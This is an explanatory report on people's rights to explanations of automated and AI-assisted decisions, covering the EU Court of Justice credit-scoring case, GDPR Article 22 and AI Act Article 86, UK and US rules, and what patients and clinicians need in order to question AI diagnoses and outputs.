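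That decision became final, but the agency gave CK no new information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected her application, saying the agency had already done enough. She sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her.

The Vienna court also noticed that the agency's account did not fit the facts. The information CK had received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, but according to the assessment behind the refusal, she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. So the court asked the Court of Justice whether a person must be able to check that an explanation is true.

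The expert had listed the minimum that CK needed. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list, but its reasoning covers most of the items.

| What the expert said CK needed | How the ruling treats it |
|---|---|
| The personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex | Required. She must be able to understand which data the agency used, and her right of access lets her check that they are correct |
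| The mathematical formula behind the score | A complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation, and the agency does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm |
| The value she received for each factor | Not required as such. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result |
| The ranges within which different data earn the same value | Not required as such, for the same reason |
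| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, to check the agency's account | No automatic right to see other people's data. The agency must give protected material to an authority or court, which decides how much she sees |

The Court of Justice held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, however complex the calculation. The Court tied this closely to the right to contest, because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively express a view on it or challenge it.

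The ruling also dealt with the contradictory score. If the agency had never given CK the profile it sent to the phone operator, her right of access covers that profile. If the two results differ, the agency must explain why. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for someone who suspects an evasive reply, because the agency must account for the calculation that led to the refusal, not a tidier one made afterwards for the customer.

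The Court held that CK is not entitled to everything, because access must not harm other people's rights or a company's legitimate trade secrets. But the agency cannot decide for itself that a secret outweighs her rights. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that particular case and can order full or partial disclosure. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

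This protects CK even if she never sees the secret material, because somebody independent can compare it with what the agency told her. But the process is slow: the Court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian decision she was trying to enforce, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long, and a patient in Holt's position could not wait.

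### A good answer and a bad one

The agency's original reply is a clear example of an insufficient answer. CK could not tell from "equal weighting" which facts had counted against her, and the score she received pointed the other way. Sending her a page of equations would not have solved the problem either. A sufficient answer might look like this, with invented details:

> We gave the phone company a score of 430 for you on 3 May. It accepts customers who score at least 450. We used your date of birth, your address and your payment history. An unpaid bill of €85 lowered your score most, and without it you would have scored 470. The higher score in our earlier letter came from a different calculation, which left out your payment history. We enclose a copy of all the data we used.

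If CK had paid the bill, she could now send the receipt and ask for a new decision. If she had never been a customer of the company that issued it, she could suspect that the agency had confused her with someone else. In either case, she would not need to know how the scoring model worked.

The letter still has a weakness because the agency chose which change to mention, and Huang and Grote warn that an organisation can choose true explanations that suit it. Perhaps CK would also have passed with an address in a richer district. She could ask how each item affected the result, rather than only the most important one, to find out. The Court of Justice did not require that much, but it left the Vienna court to judge what would be enough. With only a handful of items, a full list would still be short.

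### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 22 does not help when a human really makes the decision and only takes advice from a model. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, partly fills this gap. Its Article 86, whose current text is on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, lets affected people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers a decision based on output from certain high-risk systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms his or her health, safety or fundamental rights.

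Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Somebody like CK, whose case falls under the GDPR, should therefore use the GDPR. Article 86 matters most when an employee genuinely considered the person's file alongside an AI prediction. It is open to argument how much the employee must have relied on the prediction. The article requires only that the decision was made "on the basis of" the AI's output, but a recital (an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law) refers to decisions based "mainly" on it.

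*Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Austrian social affairs ministry, sets out what an explanation should contain. To describe the system's role, the deployer should state at what stage it used the system, how far its staff could depart from the output, and whether they did so in this case. Holt's lawyer would then know whether the employee treated 14 days as advice or as a deadline.

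The "main elements" are harder to define. The European Parliament's earlier draft expressly included the input data, but the final text does not, which could imply that deployers may leave it out. Hospes and colleagues reject this because the recital describes the explanation as a basis for exercising other rights, and people can hardly exercise them without knowing what data the decision relied on. They also want deployers to explain how much weight the main factors had, though they acknowledge that at least one legal scholar doubts the article generally requires this. Their view fits the purpose of the right better, but a deployer could plausibly argue for disclosing less.

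### Which health systems Article 86 covers

Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, except those for critical infrastructure. This excludes much clinical AI, because diagnostic software is often a medical device, and the Act classifies such devices as high-risk through a different list, Annex I. These devices must meet demanding safety requirements, but patients cannot use Article 86 to ask for an explanation of a device's output.

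Some systems are on both lists. The European Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the draft treats software that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk under Annex III. If the software is also a medical device, both sets of rules apply.

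| Use of AI | Place in the AI Act | Can Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for public health care services | Annex III, if a public authority uses the system or somebody uses it on the authority's behalf | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for health insurance | Annex III | Yes |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Annex III, and possibly Annex I as well | Yes |
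| Sorting patients by stage of disease from their gait or heartbeat | Annex III, according to the Commission's draft | Yes, if a decision about the patient follows |
| Reading a scan to diagnose a disease, as a medical device | Annex I | No, unless the system also has an Annex III use |
| Drafting the note of a routine appointment | Not an Annex III use | No |

Lund therefore cannot use Article 86 against the scribe that recorded the wrong drug. His right of access and his right to have a record corrected are more useful.

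Holt's case would depend on who provides her insurance. The entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, and ending payment for a patient who is already insured does not look like either. Her lawyer could argue that predicting how long she will need care is risk assessment, but the entry on public services would fit better. It covers systems that "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits and services, including health care. To rely on it, she would have to show that her insurer is a public authority or acts on behalf of one.

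### Whether Article 86 applies yet

On the plainest reading of the dates, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes as an effort to reduce administrative burdens and give organisations more time. The amended Article 113, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general date of 2 August 2026.

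A decision maker could still argue that the right does not yet cover any decision. Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is postponed until December 2027, so nobody can yet have received a decision based on a system that is legally high-risk under Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give this argument some support, since they treat Article 6(2) and the "corresponding obligations" as postponed together. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that lawmakers could have listed Article 86 with the other delayed provisions if they had wanted to delay it.

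Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules begin to apply, "this Regulation" applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this excludes every Annex III system in use today from the whole Act, including Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from another law firm, describes the exemption as one from the high-risk requirements, which would leave Article 86 intact. That reading would be sensible, since redesigning an old system costs much more than explaining one decision. But the wording is broader, and the Court of Justice has not settled the question.

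Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Hospes and colleagues recommend reading it to include a duty to tell people about their right to an explanation. But Article 26 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so the duty to notify does not start until December 2027. Until then, a deployer does not have to tell people that they may have a reason to use Article 86, even if that article already applies. For now, a request to a private company should cite the GDPR first and add Article 86 as a second basis.

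### The rules in Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, with new provisions. These cover significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. Organisations may make such decisions more freely than in the EU, although strict limits remain where they use health data or other sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. UK courts may take account of the ruling in CK's case but do not have to follow it.

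The word "meaningfully" helps people whose files an employee approved without reading. It also makes the employee's work part of the evidence, so in Britain, Holt's lawyer would ask who reviewed the prediction, what that person read, and whether they had authority to reject it.

In the United States, the strongest general right to reasons applies to credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application generally has to notify the applicant within 30 days. It must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

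CK would have had some advantages under these rules, because the notice arrives without a request, whether a human or a machine made the decision. But the reasons can be very short. A lender may write "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough or how much it mattered. US credit law also gives the applicant no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. These laws do not cover refusals of medical care, which fall under separate appeal rules for health insurance.

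Colorado's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with a law covering important decisions in several fields, including health care, insurance and lending. As first passed, it required organisations using a high-risk AI system to tell people so, give the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, and let people correct wrong data and appeal. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. The law may change again, so anyone in Colorado should check the current text before citing it in a request.

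### How far the duties should go

Consumer groups want the EU to make Article 86 easier to use. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), calls for official guidelines on what deployers owe people. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants any deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to give its reasons within a short, fixed period. If an explanation suggests that the deployer broke the AI Act, BEUC says the person should be able to complain under Article 85 to the authority that supervises AI systems.

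BEUC also wants the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the law, such as biased data, a lack of proper validation or ineffective human oversight. This is probably too much to expect from a letter about one decision. Finding bias usually requires results for many people, and a deployer is unlikely to volunteer evidence that it broke the law. But the letter can state who reviewed the output and what data the system used, so that a regulator knows where to look.

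Hospes and colleagues report that critics doubt Article 86 was needed, because the Act already requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent and to design them for human oversight. Those duties help the deployer understand its own system, but they do not oblige it to explain anything to the person affected, so the argument is a weak objection to having a right to explanation at all. It is a stronger objection to detailed new duties, because a deployer cannot pass on information that its provider has not supplied.

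Cost is a better objection to automatic explanations. An organisation that makes thousands of decisions a day would have to prepare explanations for many people who have no complaint, and would probably use standard paragraphs. CK received something close to a standard paragraph and learned very little from it. The EU has also just delayed the Act's main duties to give organisations more time, so adding new duties would go against the current direction of policy.

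A short automatic notice would avoid most of this burden. It could state that the decision maker used an AI system, give the main reason for the result, and describe how to get the data and a fuller explanation. The duty to give reasons for a refusal would also take little work to meet, and it may be the most useful of BEUC's proposals, because a person who gets no reply cannot tell whether the organisation used no AI, considers itself exempt or lost the request.

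### What to put in a request

A good request identifies one decision and asks for specific information, because a broad request such as "Please explain your algorithm" is likely to get a general description of the technology. The following list would suit someone in CK's position. Most of it can also be asked outside the EU, even where no law compels an answer.

1. **The decision.** Give the date, the reference number and the result, and attach the letter.
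2. **The use of AI.** Ask whether a score, prediction or other automated output played any part, which company produced it, and when.
3. **The data.** Ask for a copy of all personal data used, where each item came from, and any score or category the system assigned. For a calculated item, such as a debt-to-income ratio, ask for the figures behind it.
4. **The reasons.** Ask which items affected the result, in which direction and by how much, and what threshold applied.
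5. **What would have changed the result.** Name a fact that seems wrong or missing and ask whether correcting it would have led to a different decision.
6. **The human role.** Ask who made the final decision, what that person read, and whether he or she could depart from the output.
7. **Inconsistencies.** If an earlier reply does not fit the refusal, point to the difference and ask for the calculation that the decision maker actually used.
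8. **Secrets.** If the organisation withholds anything as a trade secret, ask it to say what it is withholding and to give the material to the data protection authority or court.
9. **Review.** State that you contest the decision, explain why, and ask for a person with authority to reconsider it.

The request should cite Article 15 of the GDPR for the data and Article 15(1)(h) for the explanation. Article 22(3) is the basis for human review where it applies. Under the GDPR, the organisation normally has one month to reply, and can take two more if the request is complex. Article 86 of the AI Act sets no deadline, so Hospes and colleagues recommend using the GDPR's.

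A month may be longer than the time allowed for an appeal. In that case, the affected person should file the appeal with the evidence already available, state that a data request is pending, and ask for permission to add to the file. Holt should send her physiotherapist's note at once.

If the reply is late or as uninformative as the one CK received, a customer in the EU can then complain to the data protection authority. The authority can demand access to all the personal data and other information it needs, including material the company will not show the customer. The complaint should quote the question the company failed to answer, so that the authority can order a specific reply.

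## What patients need to question a diagnosis or treatment recommendation

Patients who doubt a diagnosis can usually question the doctor who made it, but the doctor may not have a good answer. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose AI system has marked a nodule on a lung scan and given it an 87% probability of being cancer. The system also supplies a heat map of the parts of the image it relied on most. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises that she knows what the system concluded but not why.

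Suppose the patient had tuberculosis as a child. Tuberculosis can leave scars that look like tumours on a scan. The patient could question the diagnosis without learning how the system processes images, but would need to know what information it used, how often it is wrong and whether the doctor checked its result.

### Four kinds of information

Ploug and Holm start with what a patient might object to, then identify the information the objection requires. They treat contesting a decision as a way of asking "why", and note that developers, doctors and patients are likely to ask different "why" questions. The questions below condense their list of 13 items in four groups, and the answers are invented.

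| Kind of information | Blake's question | A usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | What did the system look at, and where did it come from? | "Only the scan we took on Monday. It did not see your earlier scans or your medical history." |
| Bias | Has anyone checked that it works for people like me? | "The maker tested it separately on men and women and found similar results. We know of no test on people with scars from tuberculosis." |
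| Performance | How often is a score like mine right, what else could this be, and what would change your mind? | "Of the last 50 patients here with scores this high, 30 had cancer. Yours could also be an old scar. If it has not grown since an earlier scan, cancer is much less likely." |
| Division of labour | Who made the diagnosis, the system or you? | "The system marked the nodule. I then examined the scan myself, and I am responsible for the diagnosis." |

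Ploug and Holm base each group of information on an interest of the patient. Information about data protects her privacy and guards against harm from old or incomplete records, and information about bias protects her from discrimination. The other two groups protect her from a wrong diagnosis, including one a doctor accepted because the system suggested it.

The answers about data and performance would help Blake most. She would learn that the system never saw her earlier scans and that one could change the diagnosis, so she could tell the doctor which hospital has one. If that scan shows that the nodule was the same size ten years ago, she has what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence.

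The answer about bias gives her a reason for caution but doesn't show that the system is wrong about her. Ploug and Holm say that a patient who can make a general case for relevant bias should sometimes be able to have her own result investigated, for example by rerunning the system on altered data. This is harder with a scan than with a form, because a scan has no separate fields for age and sex to change.

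One item on the list, the key data behind the diagnosis, may require more transparency from the model than Ploug and Holm suggest. For a scan, the system may offer only a heat map, which Ankolekar notes can show which area the algorithm used but not how it interpreted that area. Blake's doctor can give her own reasons for the diagnosis, such as the nodule's ragged edge, and another doctor could check them. But she should make clear that her reasons may not be the basis for the model's output.

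Zawati (2025), in *The Right to Explanation in AI*, doubts that a law can require useful explanations. The paper examines Quebec's Law 5, which gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions in health care. Zawati argues that such a right will either do little for patients or heavily burden doctors and hold back new technology, with "no middle ground". One reason is that nobody fully understands the most complex models.

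This is a good objection to making doctors explain a model's inner workings, but Ploug and Holm's list looks like a middle ground. They don't expect every patient to receive all 13 items, since most will be satisfied with the doctor's ordinary explanation. If a patient contests the diagnosis, the hospital has to be able to produce the rest, and it has to train staff to help her understand it. The hospital can prepare the items about training data and testing once for all patients, so the doctor only has to supply the few that concern Blake.

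### Why "90% accurate" is not enough

A hospital asked about performance might say that its system is 90% accurate. A patient can't tell from this figure how likely her own result is to be right.

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people for a disease that 2% of them have. The system has a *sensitivity* of 90%, so it flags 90% of the people who have the disease, and a *specificity* of 90%, so it clears 90% of the people who don't.

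| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Cleared | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, so "90% accurate" is true. But only 18 of the 116 people it flags have the disease, or about 16%. This share is the *positive predictive value*:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

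= (0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because the system wrongly flags a small proportion of a very large group of healthy people. A patient it clears can be much more confident in the result, since 882 of the 884 people it clears are healthy. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, and even a useless system that cleared everybody would be 98% accurate.

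The same system's flags would be right more often among patients whose symptoms already suggest the disease. If 30% of them had it, a flag would be right about 79% of the time. A patient should therefore ask, "Of the people like me that it flags, how many turn out to have the disease?" The hospital can't properly answer with the manufacturer's figure if that figure comes from tests on a different mix of patients.

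A flag in the screening example still matters, because it raises the estimate of a person's risk from 2% to about 16%. A 16% risk would usually justify another test, but it would be a poor reason to start a dangerous treatment.

Some systems give a probability, like the 87% for Blake's nodule, rather than a flag. If the probabilities are reliable, about 87 of every 100 nodules with that score are cancer. But they may be unreliable, because medical systems tend to be overconfident and their performance can drop in a new hospital or decline over time (Hatherley, 2024, *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*). In the invented answer above, only 30 of the last 50 patients with scores as high as Blake's had cancer, so her doctor should give her that figure as well as the 87%.

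### When a treatment has the wrong aim for the patient

A treatment recommendation can be medically sound and still wrong for the patient. Hatherley gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured cancer treatments likely to lengthen a patient's life over those likely to make it more comfortable. Another system, DreaMed Advisor Pro, recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under control, but some people with diabetes would accept looser control to reduce the risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

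Patients can challenge such recommendations without finding an error in the data or the model, but they need to know what the treatment is meant to achieve and what the alternatives are. Ploug and Holm's 13 items don't include the system's aim, so a patient should also ask, "What would you recommend if I cared more about staying independent than about living as long as possible?"

Hatherley thinks the aims built into an AI system pose little threat to patients' choices if the doctor knows what they are and discusses the options properly. A doctor who doesn't know what the system was designed to favour can't meet that condition.

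### Whether doctors should say that they used AI

Ploug and Holm would require doctors to volunteer only that they used advice from an AI system. Hatherley answers four arguments for a duty to tell patients this and argues that doctors have no such moral duty. He doesn't deny that telling patients may be wise, but he thinks keeping quiet is not wrong in itself. His argument covers systems that support a doctor's decision and do not keep learning after approval.

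- **Risk.** AI systems may be biased or fail in unfamiliar settings. Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix serious risks, limit the system's role or not use it, because a warning to the patient doesn't make it safer. Doctors also have biases that they don't announce.
- **The right to refuse.** In other work, Ploug and Holm argue that patients may refuse AI diagnosis because of rational concerns about its effect on society. Hatherley thinks this would let patients refuse almost anything that raises such concerns. Hospitals might also have to keep a second set of scanners without AI.
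- **Consent.** Many patients might change their minds about a treatment if they knew about the AI. Hatherley replies that patients may also react to facts a doctor has no duty to reveal. In a homophobic society, many might refuse treatment from a gay doctor.
- **Autonomy.** An opaque system may leave the doctor unable to explain a recommendation. Hatherley doubts this, but adds that disclosure wouldn't solve the problem, because the doctor could still say only that "the AI told me so".

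Hatherley also worries that disclosure could protect a hospital that used a poor system, because the hospital could claim that it had done its duty by telling the patient about the system.

These four arguments are good reasons not to treat a notice as a substitute for safety, but none of them is based on the patient's need to contest a diagnosis. Hatherley often replies that the real fault is improper use of the system, but a patient can hardly complain about improper use if nobody tells her that the doctor used one. He also borrows a comparison from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who points out that doctors draw on vague memories of lectures and on recent journal articles without listing them for patients. The comparison works when the AI is one influence among many, but not when the doctor simply approved the system's diagnosis.

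A reasonable compromise would be to tell patients when an AI output was a substantial reason for a diagnosis or recommendation, and to answer truthfully whenever they ask. The hospital could record smaller uses in the patient's file. A doctor wouldn't have to mention the software that sharpens an X-ray image.

### What people ask for and what they can use

Laws on explainability give little guidance on what to tell people. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that the laws don't specify whether an explanation should cover the whole system or one decision, or whether people should get it before or after the decision. Researchers have asked people affected by AI-assisted decisions what explanations they want, but mostly outside medicine.

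*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. The researchers gave each person an invented letter saying that the city had found an illegal rental with the help of AI, then showed them an information sheet based on the entry for a real system that Amsterdam had planned but had not used as of January 2024.

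All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The sheet listed the factors that raised their risk score, such as "street code +3.87", but this didn't satisfy them. One participant asked which rule he or she had broken and added, "Don't give me these numbers." The participants wanted a reason they could respond to, for example by producing a licence.

Participants' interest in the system itself depended on the situation and on what they already knew. Some began to question how it worked when they imagined that they had never rented out the property, because their innocence would then be hard to prove. Participants who knew little about AI mostly didn't want technical information because they weren't sure how they would use it, while those with experience of fairness in AI wanted to examine the model and how its makers had developed it. Many participants also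 wanted help from an independent person with both legal and technical knowledge.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on how explanations and appeals affect people's sense of fairness. The researchers told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan, and varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human oversaw the system and whether Kim could appeal.

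Participants rated the information as fairer when the bank explained its decision, and the procedure as fairer when Kim could appeal. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either rating. Even with an appeal, participants didn't think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object and add information, and −0.65 when a new human reviewer would decide again on the same information.

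The participants' comments show how hard it is to choose the right amount of detail. Of the 133 people who saw no explanation, 115 said the bank should give a detailed one. Of the 134 who saw one, 70 praised its level of detail, 51 wanted to know more about the process or the system, and 23 warned that more information could make the explanation harder to understand.

Both studies used imaginary decisions. Participants might have wanted different things if they had faced a real fine or been refused a loan themselves. Feeling that a procedure is fair is also different from being able to find an error in it.

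One study did include an AI system for health. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex with mostly retired residents. Each participant learned about either a system that predicts employment or a health wristband for older people, and then had to decide whether an institution should adopt it. They could question a researcher during two 15-minute periods, and in the second they also had a list of sample questions.

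The answers made participants more confident, but they still had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how much they understood. Some tried to rely on others to understand it for them. People who saw high risks asked why anyone wanted to use the system, whereas those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The study did not test whether the answers would help anyone contest a decision, but the results suggest that a doctor shouldn't take a patient's confidence as proof of understanding. A better check is to ask the patient to explain in their own words what the result means and what could change it.

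Ankolekar argues that more technical detail is unlikely to help patients and may make them less willing to question a doctor. Research on medical decisions suggests that too much technical information can overload people, who then defer to the doctor rather than think about the explanation. General education doesn't solve this, because many highly educated people also struggle with medical statistics. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using the health information they need.

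Ankolekar suggests that an explanation should cover:

- what the system recommends, and for which decision;
- how confident it is, in practical terms;
- any important limitations, such as poorer performance for some groups;
- the other options.

Developers and hospitals could test an explanation by checking whether patients can answer these questions after an appointment. Ankolekar's article is a commentary, and the research it cites on overload is about medical information in general, but its advice fits what Yurrita's participants asked for. Knowing that the model did not use her earlier scans would help Blake more than a list of its settings. Her doctor should keep the technical file available, because an expert helping her may need it.

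People may need help to contest a decision even when they have clear information. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examined access to land and housing schemes near Chennai in India and to affordable housing around Boston in the United States. Neither setting used algorithms. The researchers interviewed affected people, officials and those who helped with cases, such as lawyers and charity workers. They found that clear information was necessary but not sufficient. Helpers made it possible to contest decisions, often by supporting people throughout the process, starting long before any refusal.

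Designers have begun to build tools for people who help others contest decisions, as well as for those affected. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, developed an interface that helps social counsellors understand and challenge the results of a system for detecting welfare fraud. For a patient, the closest equivalent to a counsellor might be a relative, a patient advocate or a family doctor.

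### The case against individual explanations

If most people can't use technical explanations, regulators might do more good by spending public money on testing AI systems. Huang and Grote describe several philosophers' doubts about a right to explanation. Taylor (2024) argues that algorithmic explanations can overlook the context or fail to identify the factors that made a difference. Grote, in earlier work with Paulo (2025), argues that people need statistical skill and knowledge of the field to interpret such explanations correctly, and that an institution can't assume they have either.

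Another objection is that a right to explanation would hold AI to a higher standard than humans. Taylor argues, as do Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), that it demands more openness than people expect of ordinary services, public policy or even good science. A hospital might then reject a useful system for failing to meet a standard that its own doctors don't meet. Ploug and Holm agree that double standards would be wrong, but conclude that patients should also be able to contest doctors' diagnoses, with information suited to how doctors work.

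The alternative is to rely on expert testing, which Huang and Grote compare to the way people trust science without repeating the experiments. Most patients couldn't evaluate a validation study, and they shouldn't have to.

Vredenburgh (2022) defends a right to explanation on the grounds of "informed self-advocacy", arguing that people need to understand the rules that affect them well enough to pursue their goals and contest decisions that go wrong. Others reply that self-advocacy can't establish such a right without support from other values. But Blake clearly has an interest in self-advocacy, because she can use what she knows about her childhood illness only if somebody tells her what the diagnosis depends on.

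Expert testing could show that most of the screening system's flags are false alarms, but a flagged patient would still need information about her own case.

However, that information doesn't have to explain the algorithm. The critics' doubts apply mainly to explanations of how a model produced its output, and much less to a statement of which scan the doctor used, what else the nodule could be and which test would show what it is. An expert can also help the patient interpret technical information. If a hospital has to give a full technical account to an expert acting for the patient, the patient's lack of statistical training is a weaker reason to withhold it.

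### What a second opinion can settle

Another doctor can examine Blake's scan, compare it with her old one and decide whether she needs a biopsy (a tissue sample), without knowing anything about the AI system. This second review addresses the question she cares about most, whether she has cancer, and can also reveal an error outside the model, such as a scan filed under the wrong name.

A second opinion is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Of the 116 people the screening system flagged, 18 have the disease. If a second examination is also right about 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, and its errors are independent of the system's, it will find the disease in about 16 of the 18 and wrongly report it in about 10 of the other 98. A person with two positive results therefore has about a 62% chance of having the disease. If the second result is negative,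 her chance falls back to 2%, the same as before the screening.

The second opinion adds much less if the second doctor repeats the first one's mistakes. This could happen if both clinics use the same AI product, or if the first result influences the second doctor. Some hospitals use AI as the second opinion, so Blake should ask who or what will examine her scan. Her clinic should send the original images and her earlier scans, and she can ask the second doctor to form an opinion before reading the AI score or the first report.

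If the doctors disagree, they should look for a fact that would show which of them is right, such as growth since the earlier scan or the result of a biopsy. They may instead disagree about treatment because they have different aims, and then the patient's own priorities should matter most.

A second opinion can't show whether the first hospital used Blake's data properly, or whether her doctor examined the scan before accepting the AI result. She would need the hospital's records for that. A second opinion also can't show bias against a group. Ploug and Holm suggest checking for such bias by comparing a system's diagnoses with those of health professionals.

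Getting another opinion takes time and may cost money. If a delay could be dangerous, Blake should book the biopsy while she waits for the other opinion, because agreeing to the test doesn't mean accepting the diagnosis.

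## What clinicians need to disagree with an AI output

A clinician who spots a wrong output can stop it from becoming a decision that a patient has to contest. Blake's radiologist, for example, could look up the old scan and disregard the 87% score. But first she has to suspect that the score is wrong, and she may have only a few minutes for each scan.

### The steps at the point of care

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. Nine would start with the patient summary, then check their thinking against a medical algorithm (a set procedure for choosing a treatment), and look at the AI recommendation last. They would then have to decide whether to follow the recommendation and what to write in the chart.

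| Step | What the clinician has to find out | Information that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view | What do I think is wrong, and what would I do? | The patient, the chart and the images, before the output appears |
| Compare it with the output | Is the system meant for this patient, and how far can I trust it here? | Intended use, results in similar patients, uncertainty about this case |
| Check the facts | Did the system have the right facts, and are they current? | A dated list of the input data, with a link from each item to the chart |
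| Accept or override | What explains the difference between us? | Findings the system lacked, guidelines, a colleague to ask |
| Record why | Could another clinician follow my reasoning? | A place in the chart for the output, the decision and the reason |

Suppose a system recommends a full dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys, and the patient's last kidney test is eight months old. A doctor who sees only the dose would have to work out what information it was based on. If the screen also shows "kidney function normal, test of 3 March" and links to the result, she can see within seconds that she should order a new test.

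A list of inputs also shows clinicians what information the system lacked. The physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study expected wrongly entered chart data to cause mistakes. They also doubted that the data would capture physical examinations, bedside conversations or a patient's social problems.

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) used a similar scenario with nine doctors and a school version with five teachers. Participants most often asked for cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines and research papers. One doctor wanted to know how many patients the data covered and whether they came from one institution or the whole country. These requests concern the medical evidence around the output more than how it was calculated.

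Researchers disagree about whether clinicians should form a view before they see the output. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, suggest that software could require this to make users think for themselves. But research on earlier diagnostic software found that suggestions helped more when they came before physicians had settled on a hypothesis. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion. Writing that view down first helps if the decision is later disputed, because a reviewer can see whether the output changed it.

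### Experiments with wrong outputs

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) was an early, large test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

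The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI. They then saw six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, similar to the heat map on Blake's scan.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
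| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

(The last four accuracies are the baseline plus the change that Jabbour and colleagues reported.)

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as many points as the standard model raised it. Explanations reduced the loss by about 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study neither shows a benefit nor rules out a modest one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations did contain a clue to the bias, because they highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which does not explain why a patient cannot breathe.

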